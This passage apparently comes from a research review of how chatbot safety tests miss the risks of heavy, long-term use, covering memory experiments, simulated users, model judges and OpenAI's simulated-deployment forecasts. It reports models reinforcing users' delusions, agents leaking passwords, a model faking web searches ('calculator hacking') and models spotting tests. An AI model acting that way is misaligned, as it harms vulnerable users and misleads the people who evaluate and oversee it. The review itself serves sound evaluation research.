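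In a second experiment, the researchers gave coding agents access to files with unique fake passwords, then searched the agents' output for those passwords, which meant they didn't need a judge. They also added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of harmless, unrelated notes to the agents' memory. The agents exposed passwords more often as the notes got longer in all seven combinations of model and software platform. There were only 20 probes, so a rate of 10% means two of them. But the result suggests that even irrelevant notes can make an agent less careful.

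Leaking a password is very different from encouraging a delusion, so these rates are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. But the same design would work well for studying them. With a user's consent, researchers could copy the chatbot's memory after a week, a month and six months, then run the same mental-health prompts with each copy. Differences in the responses would show the effect of the accumulated memory, even if the user's mood or questions had changed in the meantime.

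### OpenAI's safety summaries

Memory can also make responses safer, because some dangers are visible only across conversations. Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday that his former partner has ruined his life and will regret it. Many people say such things after a separation. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks when the evening class at a particular gym ends and whether its car park has cameras. On its own, that could be an ordinary question about safety, but together the two conversations suggest that he may be planning to wait for her.

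Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is planning such an attack, and that the Monday complaint is 50 times as common among those users as among everyone else and the Thursday question 40 times as common. The chance that he is planning an attack is then about 1 in 2,000 given the complaint alone and about 1 in 2,500 given the question alone. If the two signs are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds by 2,000, which raises the chance to about 1 in 50. He is still probably harmless, but the chatbot has good reason to withhold the details and try to calm him down. A chatbot without memory would see only Thursday's question.

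In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalises responses, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully.

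OpenAI tested these changes on deliberately difficult cases, both within long single conversations and across several conversations. The figures across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI reported how much the rate of safe responses improved, but not the rates before or after. It didn't specify whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each improvement sets an upper limit on the earlier rate.

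| Type of case | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate, if relative | Highest possible earlier rate, if in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% | 48% |

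On either reading, ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe response in at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm cases across conversations before the improvement. Its current failure rate is unknown. The share of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%, since both are relative improvements of about 39%.

The figures also combine the effects of the summaries and the extra training. To separate them, OpenAI would have to run the retrained model on the same cases with and without summaries, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared agents with and without memory.

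In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless person as dangerous, and linking sessions reduces privacy even when the notes are accurate. But OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses generated with the notes and those generated without them.

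The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they might not have helped Allan Brooks, whose false belief grew over three weeks without a threat to anyone. For people who show signs of these dangers, a test on a fresh account could make ChatGPT look less safe than it is, because the account has no earlier conversations to summarise. Switching memory off on an existing account doesn't reliably reproduce an account with no history, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

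## Testing over hundreds of turns: replayed logs, simulated users and human participants

A test with hundreds of messages needs a source for the user's side of the conversation. Researchers can reuse a real person's messages, have a language model play the user, or recruit people to talk to the chatbot.

DelusionEval, the test built from 18 people's chat logs, replays real transcripts and has the tested model write only the next reply at each point. A simulated user is a second language model told to play a person it has been given a description of. It writes an opening message, then responds to each of the tested model's replies. In a study with human participants, researchers usually control only which version of the chatbot each person gets.

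Some tests fall between replay and simulation. Researchers prepare the user's messages beforehand, but the conversation history contains the tested model's own replies.

| Method | User's messages | Earlier chatbot replies in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real and fixed | Fixed, usually from another model |
| Scripted user | Invented and fixed | From the tested model |
| Simulated user | Invented, but respond to the chatbot | From the tested model |
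| Human participant | Real, and respond to the chatbot | From the tested model |

### Replaying real conversations

Every model in a replay receives the same histories, so differences between models can't come from chance differences in how a conversation developed. But the user's messages in the transcript were replies to the original chatbot. If a new model would have challenged the user's belief at message 4, the exchange at message 300 might never have happened.

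A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a failure rate. Suppose a new model endorses a false belief in 2% of its replies when its previous reply did not endorse it, and in 80% when its previous reply did. Let *p* be the long-run share of its replies that endorse the belief. Then

*p* = 0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%. A replay of transcripts in which the old chatbot had just endorsed the belief would give 80%, and a replay of transcripts in which it hadn't would give 2%. Neither is close to the rate in the model's own conversations, even before allowing for how the user would react.

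The 80% would still be worth knowing, because when a company replaces the model behind its product, people can continue old conversations with the new model. The old model's replies are then part of the conversation, and Nicholls and colleagues point out that the API does not mark them as different from the new model's own.

Privacy limits replay more than cost does. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifying details, then had eight team members check the excerpts by hand. They kept the excerpts to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably anonymize longer ones. They have therefore not released the histories with up to 400 added messages, the part of their data most relevant to heavy use. Stanford cautions in its summary of the project that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

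Nicholls and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by having a researcher play Lee, the man who came to believe that reality was a simulation. They published the whole history, about 30,000 tokens, so any team can run a new model on it. A researcher who has consulted psychiatrists and read case reports may play such a person well, but the history still reflects only one researcher's portrayal.

### The main tests with simulated users

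The best known of these tests is Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations in which an open model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". Each conversation has 20 exchanges, and GPT-5 scores every reply for nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy and delusion reinforcement. In the 2025 launch results, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

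Tim Hua, another researcher, soon ran a similar test with different characters for about $100. Grok-4 played nine people whose psychosis worsened over 12 messages, and it also graded the replies of eleven models. One character, a divorced data analyst, first asked about prime numbers in nature and ended up selling her house to fund a YouTube channel about them. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and encouraged a character who planned to jump off a peak.

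Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with Hua's characters. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI Craziness Notes*, Hua guesses that the results differed because his characters were visibly under stress, having lost a job or a marriage, while Spiral-Bench's were not. If so, a model's score depends heavily on whether the simulated user shows obvious signs of trouble, and a ranking from one set of characters may not hold for another.

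Two other studies used scripted users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) reports the test that McGill University described, which ran eight models through sixteen 12-turn scenarios. The larger study, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), started from 18 reports of real cases of severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which made 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote the user's messages, following clinical descriptions of how each condition progresses.

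Four models answered these messages in 8,640 conversations averaging about 18 exchanges. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, rated 37% of the scored replies as making the situation worse. GPT-5 improved the situation in about 87% of its replies, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. On average, replies improved over the first four stages, as the signs of distress became more obvious. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% at the first stage to 93% at the fourth. Only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and the other three models did much worse there than at the fourth.

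The weakness of a script is clearest when a model does well, because the user's next message can't change in response. In one scenario, a girl wrote that she had shoved her father into a table and he had gone quiet. GPT-5 asked whether he was breathing and told her to call an ambulance. A real person might have called one, but the girl's next message was already written. The study therefore measures how models respond as someone gets steadily worse, but not whether good replies would have stopped the decline.

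Liu, Zheng and colleagues scored 27 conversations in the pilot mentioned earlier, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, with three conversations for each of its nine simulated users. The scale ran from −1 to 4 and measured endorsement of unsupported beliefs. Regular prompts to return to the facts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. The prompts did no better than a single safety instruction at the start, as the two averages differed by only 0.03 points.

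The judges in the pilot did not see the interventions, but the replies contained clues to them. A program correctly guessed which of the three conditions a conversation came from 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The judges might have picked up the same clues and favoured replies that sounded cautious. The pilot used only nine invented people and 12 turns, so it justifies a larger test but does not establish how well the remedy works.

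### The audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, August 2026) is the most thoroughly checked of these studies. It created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and insecure attachment, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine models, 810 in total.

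Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to provoke an unsafe reply while staying in character. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. Concerning replies were most common for users with psychosis and mania, and least common for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Simulated users without a mental-health problem received much less concerning replies, even when they had the same aims.

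Concerning replies became more common as conversations went on, with the steepest increases for mania and psychosis. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, so the increase reflects both the length of the conversations and the pressure from users, as in other adversarial tests.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also measured how one reply affects the rest of a conversation, which replay leaves out. They took 482 conversations in which a model had given a clearly concerning reply and had a simulated user and the model continue each one twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer replacement. Over the next five exchanges, the model's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale after the safer reply, and the difference did not fade significantly. One safer reply therefore improved later ones, but only modestly, at least over five exchanges.

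The table gives the size and length of the simulated and scripted tests described so far. Several of these studies count an exchange as one turn.

| Test | Simulated users or scenarios | Exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral-Bench | 30 | 20 |
| Hua | 9 | 12 |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | 16 | up to 12 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 2,160 | about 18 |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 | up to 12 |
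| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 | up to 10 |

None comes close to the length of heavy use. The 810 conversations contain about 12,700 messages in total, fewer than the average of 20,600 per person in the logs behind DelusionEval. Each conversation also stands alone, so they can't show what happens when someone returns the next day.

### How simulated users differ from real people

Comparisons between simulated and real users come mostly from customer service, web search and similar tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers but 63.6% with real ones. The paper describes the simulation as an "easy mode" because the simulated customers were wordy and polite, gave all the relevant information at the start and put up with the agent's mistakes.

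How much simulated users differ from real ones depends on the task. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users wrote messages about as long as real users' but used polite phrases such as "please" in 39% of them, compared with 20% for real users, and asked twice as many questions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap.

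Better instructions help only partly. *Lost in Simulation* reduced some of the differences by asking for less politeness. But when *AutoSim* instructed its model to write tersely, or showed it examples of real messages, a classifier could still easily distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Matching the average message length did not give the simulated users the same goals as real users.

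These results matter for safety tests in three ways, the first of which concerns disclosure. Someone in a crisis may mention it late, indirectly or not at all, whereas a simulated user with a detailed psychiatric profile may reveal it within a few messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that, outside the most extreme homicide scenarios, the models they tested generally handled obvious distress better than early signs. Simulated users who disclose too readily could therefore make models look safer than they are.

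Hua's characters also changed faster, going from curiosity to disaster in 12 messages, while Brooks's belief grew over three weeks. A sudden decline is easier to notice but puts more pressure on the model in each message, so it is unclear whether the faster pace makes models look safer or less safe than they are.

The third difference is persistence. Weilnhammer and colleagues usually stopped once a model had failed, but a real person can carry on for months after a bad reply. Simulated users can also give in too quickly. In one conversation from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and at the hospital while still typing. ChatGPT responded as though this were happening in real time.

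Some evidence supports the simulations. The 27 doctors who reviewed messages for Weilnhammer and colleagues gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and rated only 1% of the exchanges "clearly artificial". But each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time, so the ratings don't show whether a natural-sounding message came far too early in the conversation. Neither this audit nor the study by Kirgis and colleagues calibrated its simulated users against real conversations.

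### What human participants can and can't test

Only studies with people can show what a chatbot does to its users. Replays and simulations measure the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether a person would have believed it, slept less or stopped seeing friends. The trials by OpenAI and MIT and by Kirk and colleagues measured such effects, but participants used the chatbots for only minutes a day.

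Researchers can't ethically keep increasing someone's chatbot use until it harms them. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a chatbot designed for clinical use that its developers would not test on patients in crisis. They instead used simulated scenarios that drew on what participants had written earlier in the study.

People can play a vulnerable user without being one, as the researcher behind Lee did. Professional red-teamers also write test conversations, but they tend to look for other problems. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. They concluded that these practitioners' view of risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and who the user is.

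A company could learn more without leading anyone into danger by randomly choosing which existing users get a new model first, then comparing signs of crisis among heavy users of the old and new models. Both groups would be using a product that the company already considers fit for release. The comparison would come too late to prevent the release, but it could show whether scores in simulated tests predict anything about real people.

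### Whether model judges agree with clinicians

A test with realistic conversations still fails if the replies are scored wrongly. In the 810-conversation audit, the doctors gave 488 ratings of how concerning a reply was. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the model judge's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors. Kirgis and colleagues also found that each of their two human graders agreed more with the model judge than with the other grader.

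The correlation of 0.49 is low partly because the doctors' ratings were so inconsistent, which limits how well any judge could do. If each doctor's rating is a shared opinion plus random error, a judge that matched the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √0.41, or 0.64, with a single doctor. The actual judge's correlation with the shared opinion would then be 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77.

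The calculation can't detect mistakes the doctors share, and the doctors may not have been the right experts. Only ten gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. On whole conversations, the judge agreed well with one of the study's psychiatrists (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement) and even better with a judge from another company (a correlation of 0.91). The two judges, both language models, may agree so closely partly because they make the same mistakes.

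Judges can also favour particular models. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that a judge rated its own model's replies as less concerning than other judges did. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.0 to 1.9, on a scale where 10 is the worst. That was still lower than the next best model's 3.0 in the original audit, so Sonnet's first place probably didn't depend on having Claude in those roles.

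Human raters can agree much more than the doctors did. Nicholls and colleagues trained three raters to score ten narrowly defined behaviours, and their agreement reached 0.86. The doctors used a slider to answer a general question about safety. Vague scoring rules therefore seem to cause much of the disagreement, and a judge trained to imitate vague human ratings would have the same problem.

It is harder to decide how much of the conversation a judge should read. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their judge the scenario but no earlier messages, so that a model's previous replies wouldn't influence the score for the current one. Such a judge could approve a warm reply that deepens someone's dependence because it follows fifty others like it. The DelusionEval judge read the whole history and could detect this, but the length of the history might affect its scores. Researchers could score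 a sample both ways and have clinicians review the replies on which the scores differ. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a broader check, in which experts rate the scenarios and simulated conversations as well as the judge's verdicts.

### Testing the model or the product

Almost all long tests use the API, because software can run thousands of conversations through it. The consumer product adds its own instructions, filters and memory, and it may send sensitive messages to a different model. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by running 14 Spiral-Bench scenarios on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT's website. Research assistants copied each message into the website by hand, for 20 exchanges per conversation.

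GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as escalation and harmful advice, through the API as on the website. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. An API test would therefore have overstated the danger of GPT-4o and understated that of GPT-5, so researchers can't correct for the interface by applying the same adjustment to every model.

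Some of this could be chance, because each combination had 14 conversations and the simulated user's messages differed each time. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the interface difference for sycophancy. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 1.98 through the API and 1.66 on the website, while GPT-5 scored almost the same on both. The large gap in referrals is less likely to be chance.

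The results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive through the API. In October, it showed roughly the reverse, although OpenAI presented it as the same model. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, which suggests that the difference came from a change OpenAI made to GPT-5 rather than from a change in the test.

Researchers can test the product itself, but usually only briefly. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao on their consumer platforms, with one prompt in each new conversation. Kirgis and colleagues ran longer product tests, but used temporary chats without memory. No test described here combines the real product, stored memory and hundreds of messages.

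### A month of simulated use, step by step

Such a test is possible, and most of its parts already exist. Suppose researchers want to know how a chatbot treats someone who exchanges 200 messages with it every day for 30 days. That is close to the pace of the longest log behind DelusionEval, which averaged 208 messages a day. They could proceed as follows:

1. Each morning, the model playing the user receives a description of the person, a diary of the previous days and a new event, such as a sleepless night. Every tested chatbot faces the same events.
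2. The simulated user starts a new conversation of 100 exchanges. The chatbot also receives the product's instructions and its stored notes about the user.
3. In the evening, the memory system updates the notes, and the model playing the user updates the diary.
4. After days 1, 7, 14 and 30, the researchers freeze a copy of the notes and that day's conversation. They put the same 40 probes to the chatbot, five times each, with no history, with the notes alone, and with both the notes and the conversation. They save none of the probes or replies to the memory.
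5. A model judge scores all the replies, and clinicians who don't know which day or condition a reply came from score a sample.

As in the frozen-memory experiments of the previous section, the probes stay the same at each checkpoint, and the replies without notes serve as a baseline. Adding the day's conversation shows the effect of a long session. If replies to probes with no history change during the month, the company has probably updated the model.

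Most of the cost comes from rereading the conversation for every reply. If every message has *m* tokens, the input for reply number *k* is (2*k* − 1)*m* tokens. Over *n* exchanges, the total is

*m*(1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1)) = *mn*².

At 250 tokens per message, close to the average in Lee's conversation, 10 exchanges require 25,000 input tokens and 100 exchanges require 2.5 million, a hundred times as many. The table also assumes 2,000 tokens each for the notes and for the simulated user's description and diary. The judge reads the previous 20 messages when it scores an ordinary reply, but only the probe and the scoring rules when it scores a reply to a probe.

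| Step | Input tokens for one month |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies | 81 million |
| Simulated user's messages | 80 million |
| Updates to notes and diary | 3 million |
| Probes at four checkpoints | 44 million |
| Judging | 20 million |
| Total | 228 million |

The models would also write about 2.6 million tokens. If input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens cost $5 per million, the month would cost about $240. Running the 30 user profiles from the Nature Medicine audit on nine chatbots would cost about $65,000. The most capable models cost more, but many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which is most of the text here.

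Human checking would cost more. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid their doctors $65 a session, or about $4 per rating. At that rate, one rating for each of the 2,400 replies to probes would cost nearly $10,000 for one simulated month, about 40 times as much as the tokens.

Keeping the whole month in one conversation would require 2.25 billion input tokens for the chatbot's replies alone, 30 times as many as separate daily conversations would. The conversation would reach 1.5 million tokens. Four of the five models that Nicholls and colleagues tested can't process that many at once, so the product would have to drop or summarise the older messages.

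Outside researchers would struggle to run the test on the consumer product. At a minute per exchange, copying 3,000 exchanges by hand takes 50 hours per simulated user. If the memory system updates its notes according to the date, the test may also have to last a calendar month. The company that makes the product could automate the copying and change the system's clock.

Researchers would need to check the simulated user before relying on the results. In the logs behind DelusionEval, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. If the simulated user reached 80% by the third day, they would know its decline was too fast. Since matching one average doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour, they could also give the model simulating the user a real person's messages from their first week, with consent, and compare the second week it generates with what the person actually wrote.

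A second simulated user who talks about cooking and homework for the same number of messages would show whether conversation length alone affects the replies. Researchers could also give one chatbot a month of conversation history from another. If a chatbot responds safely after its own history but not after the other chatbot's, its safety depends on keeping the conversation from going wrong in the first place.

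Repeating the whole month matters more than adding probes, because all the probes at a checkpoint share the same history. In the Nature Medicine audit, scores from repeated conversations of up to ten exchanges agreed fairly well (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). But over 3,000 exchanges, a small difference on the first day has far more time to grow, so two runs with the same simulated user could end very differently.

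## What a test set can be representative of

The third premise of the argument is that published tests under-sample the conditions of heavy use. A test set can be designed to represent ordinary traffic, the hardest cases or the people most at risk, and one that represents one of these well may miss the other two.

A set that represents ordinary traffic contains each kind of message in the proportion users send it, so its failure rate estimates how often the released model will fail. A set of the hardest cases contains conversations in which a bad response is likely, which helps developers find weaknesses and compare models. To build a set that represents people at risk, developers select the people first and then include whatever they send, however harmless it looks.

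Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, 5,000 of them from people in crisis. In 1,000 of these, they openly discuss suicide or a delusion. In the other 4,000, they ask everyday questions, such as how to lose weight quickly. A random sample of 2,000 of the million messages would contain about two of the open discussions and eight of these everyday questions, too few to measure a failure rate for either. A set of hard cases might contain all 1,000 open discussions and none of the 4,000 everyday questions. A set built around the people in crisis would contain all 5,000 messages, but its failure rate would be a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails on the other 995,000.

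### Public benchmarks and real queries

AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) are public collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether models refuse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Kaur measured similarity by shared words and, separately, by a neural network's representation of meaning. By either measure, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 to 0.19) as to the real queries (about 0.06).

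Some of this gap is expected, because real queries cover so many subjects that two chosen at random would also have little in common. When Kaur compared whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

The comparison is good evidence that a failure rate on these benchmarks doesn't describe ordinary traffic. It can't show whether the benchmarks represent the hardest cases, because Kaur points out that the real queries come from ordinary use, not from people attacking a model. It also covers only single prompts, so it gives no information about length, sessions or memory.

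Kaur adds that a model that never fails on a test set could still fail on every message of a kind the set leaves out. A perfect score on any test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless there is some reason to think that the mix of messages in the test resembles the mix in deployment.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The most direct way to make the two mixes alike is to build the test from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method, published in July 2026, has five steps:

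1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a model judge to label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each label is the forecast for the new model.
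5. After the release, run the same judge on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate and encouraging emotional reliance, and nine were actions, such as inventing the output of a tool.

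The forecasts did best at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In 13 cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the set predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

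The 92% is weak evidence about the harms most often linked to heavy use. None of the 13 cases involved self-harm, because its rate never changed by that much. The comparison with hard prompts didn't cover delusions or emotional reliance. For self-harm, both methods correctly predicted the direction of change in the same two of three cases.

The forecasts of actual rates do cover these categories. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies.

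| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three, OpenAI would have forecast slightly better by assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, but it rose by a factor of two and a half. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change, although it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

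The worst error was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the source of the errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any remaining difference from production had to come from the test environment, such as tools that worked differently. The test environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead would have caused an error of about 2.5-fold at most.

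When conversations are replayed to a new model, its failure rate can depend on which model wrote the earlier replies, but this effect was limited between neighbouring models of the GPT-5 series. It could be larger between models that behave as differently as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

A faulty test environment may have caused the method to miss the rise in emotional reliance, as it caused most of the other large errors. The method may also have missed the rise because it scores only one reply, and dependence can grow as the user and the new model respond to each other.

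Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the items in each of several conventional tests and 5.4% of production conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the production rate than to the rates for conventional tests. The conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and scheming, so the figures may not apply to simulated conversations with a distressed user.

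Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can use the same method on WildChat. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. WildChat has few reliable histories of individual users, though, so it would be a poor basis for forecasts about heavy users.

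### Heavy users in a random sample of turns

Simulated deployment is the clearest counterexample to the third premise. Every eligible turn has the same chance of selection, so someone who sends 1,000 messages is 1,000 times as likely to supply any given item as someone who sends one. A conversation with 400 user messages has 400 chances to enter the sample, and 200 of those come from its second half. In the formula (*h* − *t*) × (*H* − *L*), the test's share of heavy use, *t*, equals the true share, *h*, for the traffic sampled, so the first bracket is zero and the test doesn't understate the overall failure rate by leaving out heavy use.

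An overall rate can hide a much higher rate among heavy users. Suppose that 1% of replies go to people in very long conversations, and that a model encourages emotional reliance in 2% of those replies and 0.012% of all others. Its overall rate is then 32 per 100,000, about the same as GPT-5.4's. A second model, whose risk was equally small in every reply, could have the same overall rate. A company could release either model based on the same forecast, although the first puts some of its heaviest users at far greater risk.

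OpenAI removes the links to accounts before the analysis, so the researchers can't count how many people received the failing replies. They could still sort the failures by the number of earlier turns, because they have the conversation up to each sampled message, but the paper gives only overall rates.

A low failure rate across all traffic doesn't show that the rate is low for a small group of users. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 10 in every 100,000 messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures aren't comparable, because they use different definitions and come from different models and dates. If they were, they would suggest that the model failed in about half of its replies to messages with such signs.

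The sample also leaves out much of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, API and Codex traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply, so a person who talked all day to one of the faster Instant models would not appear. The paper doesn't specify whether the new model received the notes ChatGPT had stored about each user. If it didn't, the forecasts leave out any effect of memory.

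The audit can miss new kinds of misbehaviour if they are rare enough. The researchers assume that it will detect anything that occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A behaviour has a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times if it occurs 20 times on average in a sample of that size, so the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 0.003%. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. If each message received one reply, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about half a million times a week.

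This threshold applies to the whole sample, so if heavy users receive 1% of the replies, a new behaviour that affects only them would have to appear in about 0.3% of their replies to reach it. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for it.

### Tests built from the hardest cases

Since dangerous conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, companies also collect them on purpose. For the tests it published in October 2025, OpenAI chose examples likely to produce undesired responses and warned that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. GPT-5's compliance rose from 27% to 92% on the mental-health test, and OpenAI ran tests of similar size on suicide and emotional reliance. It also estimated how much undesired responses had fallen in real traffic.

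| Subject | Failure rate in test, earlier GPT-5 | Failure rate in test, new GPT-5 | Fall in test | Estimated fall in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed improvement on all three subjects, but on two of them they overestimated the improvement in production. For suicide, the test and production estimates are close, although the production figure also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the same time.

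The way developers choose hard cases can produce such a gap. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of difficult prompts, and their failures are independent. If a company builds its test only from prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new model will score 90%, even though the two are equally safe. The fall in production shows that GPT-5 did improve, so selection can't be the whole explanation here.

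The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new that month, and their scores rose far more than those for most of the older categories. The score for threatening hate, for example, went from 78.0% to 79.1%, according to OpenAI's accompanying addendum to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI had just trained the model to handle mental health and reliance better, so a large gain there is plausible. A large gain would also be expected from a test built around the old model's mistakes.

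A hard test set and live traffic can give opposite results on whether a new model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early results from A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model and others keep the old one. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard conversations about emotional reliance. In live traffic it did better, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be right because a model can improve in common situations while getting worse in extreme ones. A company that cares mainly about severe harm might reasonably give the hard conversations more weight, but the conversations it chose may not resemble those of the people who are severely harmed.

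Anthropic's results from December 2025 show how much a score depends on the test set. In its single-turn test, Anthropic used synthetic requests, including some from imagined users in crisis who asked for methods of self-harm. It also ran multi-turn conversations and had its models take over older real conversations partway through. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
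|---|---|---|
| Single requests with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% |
| Older real conversations, continued | 36% | 73% |

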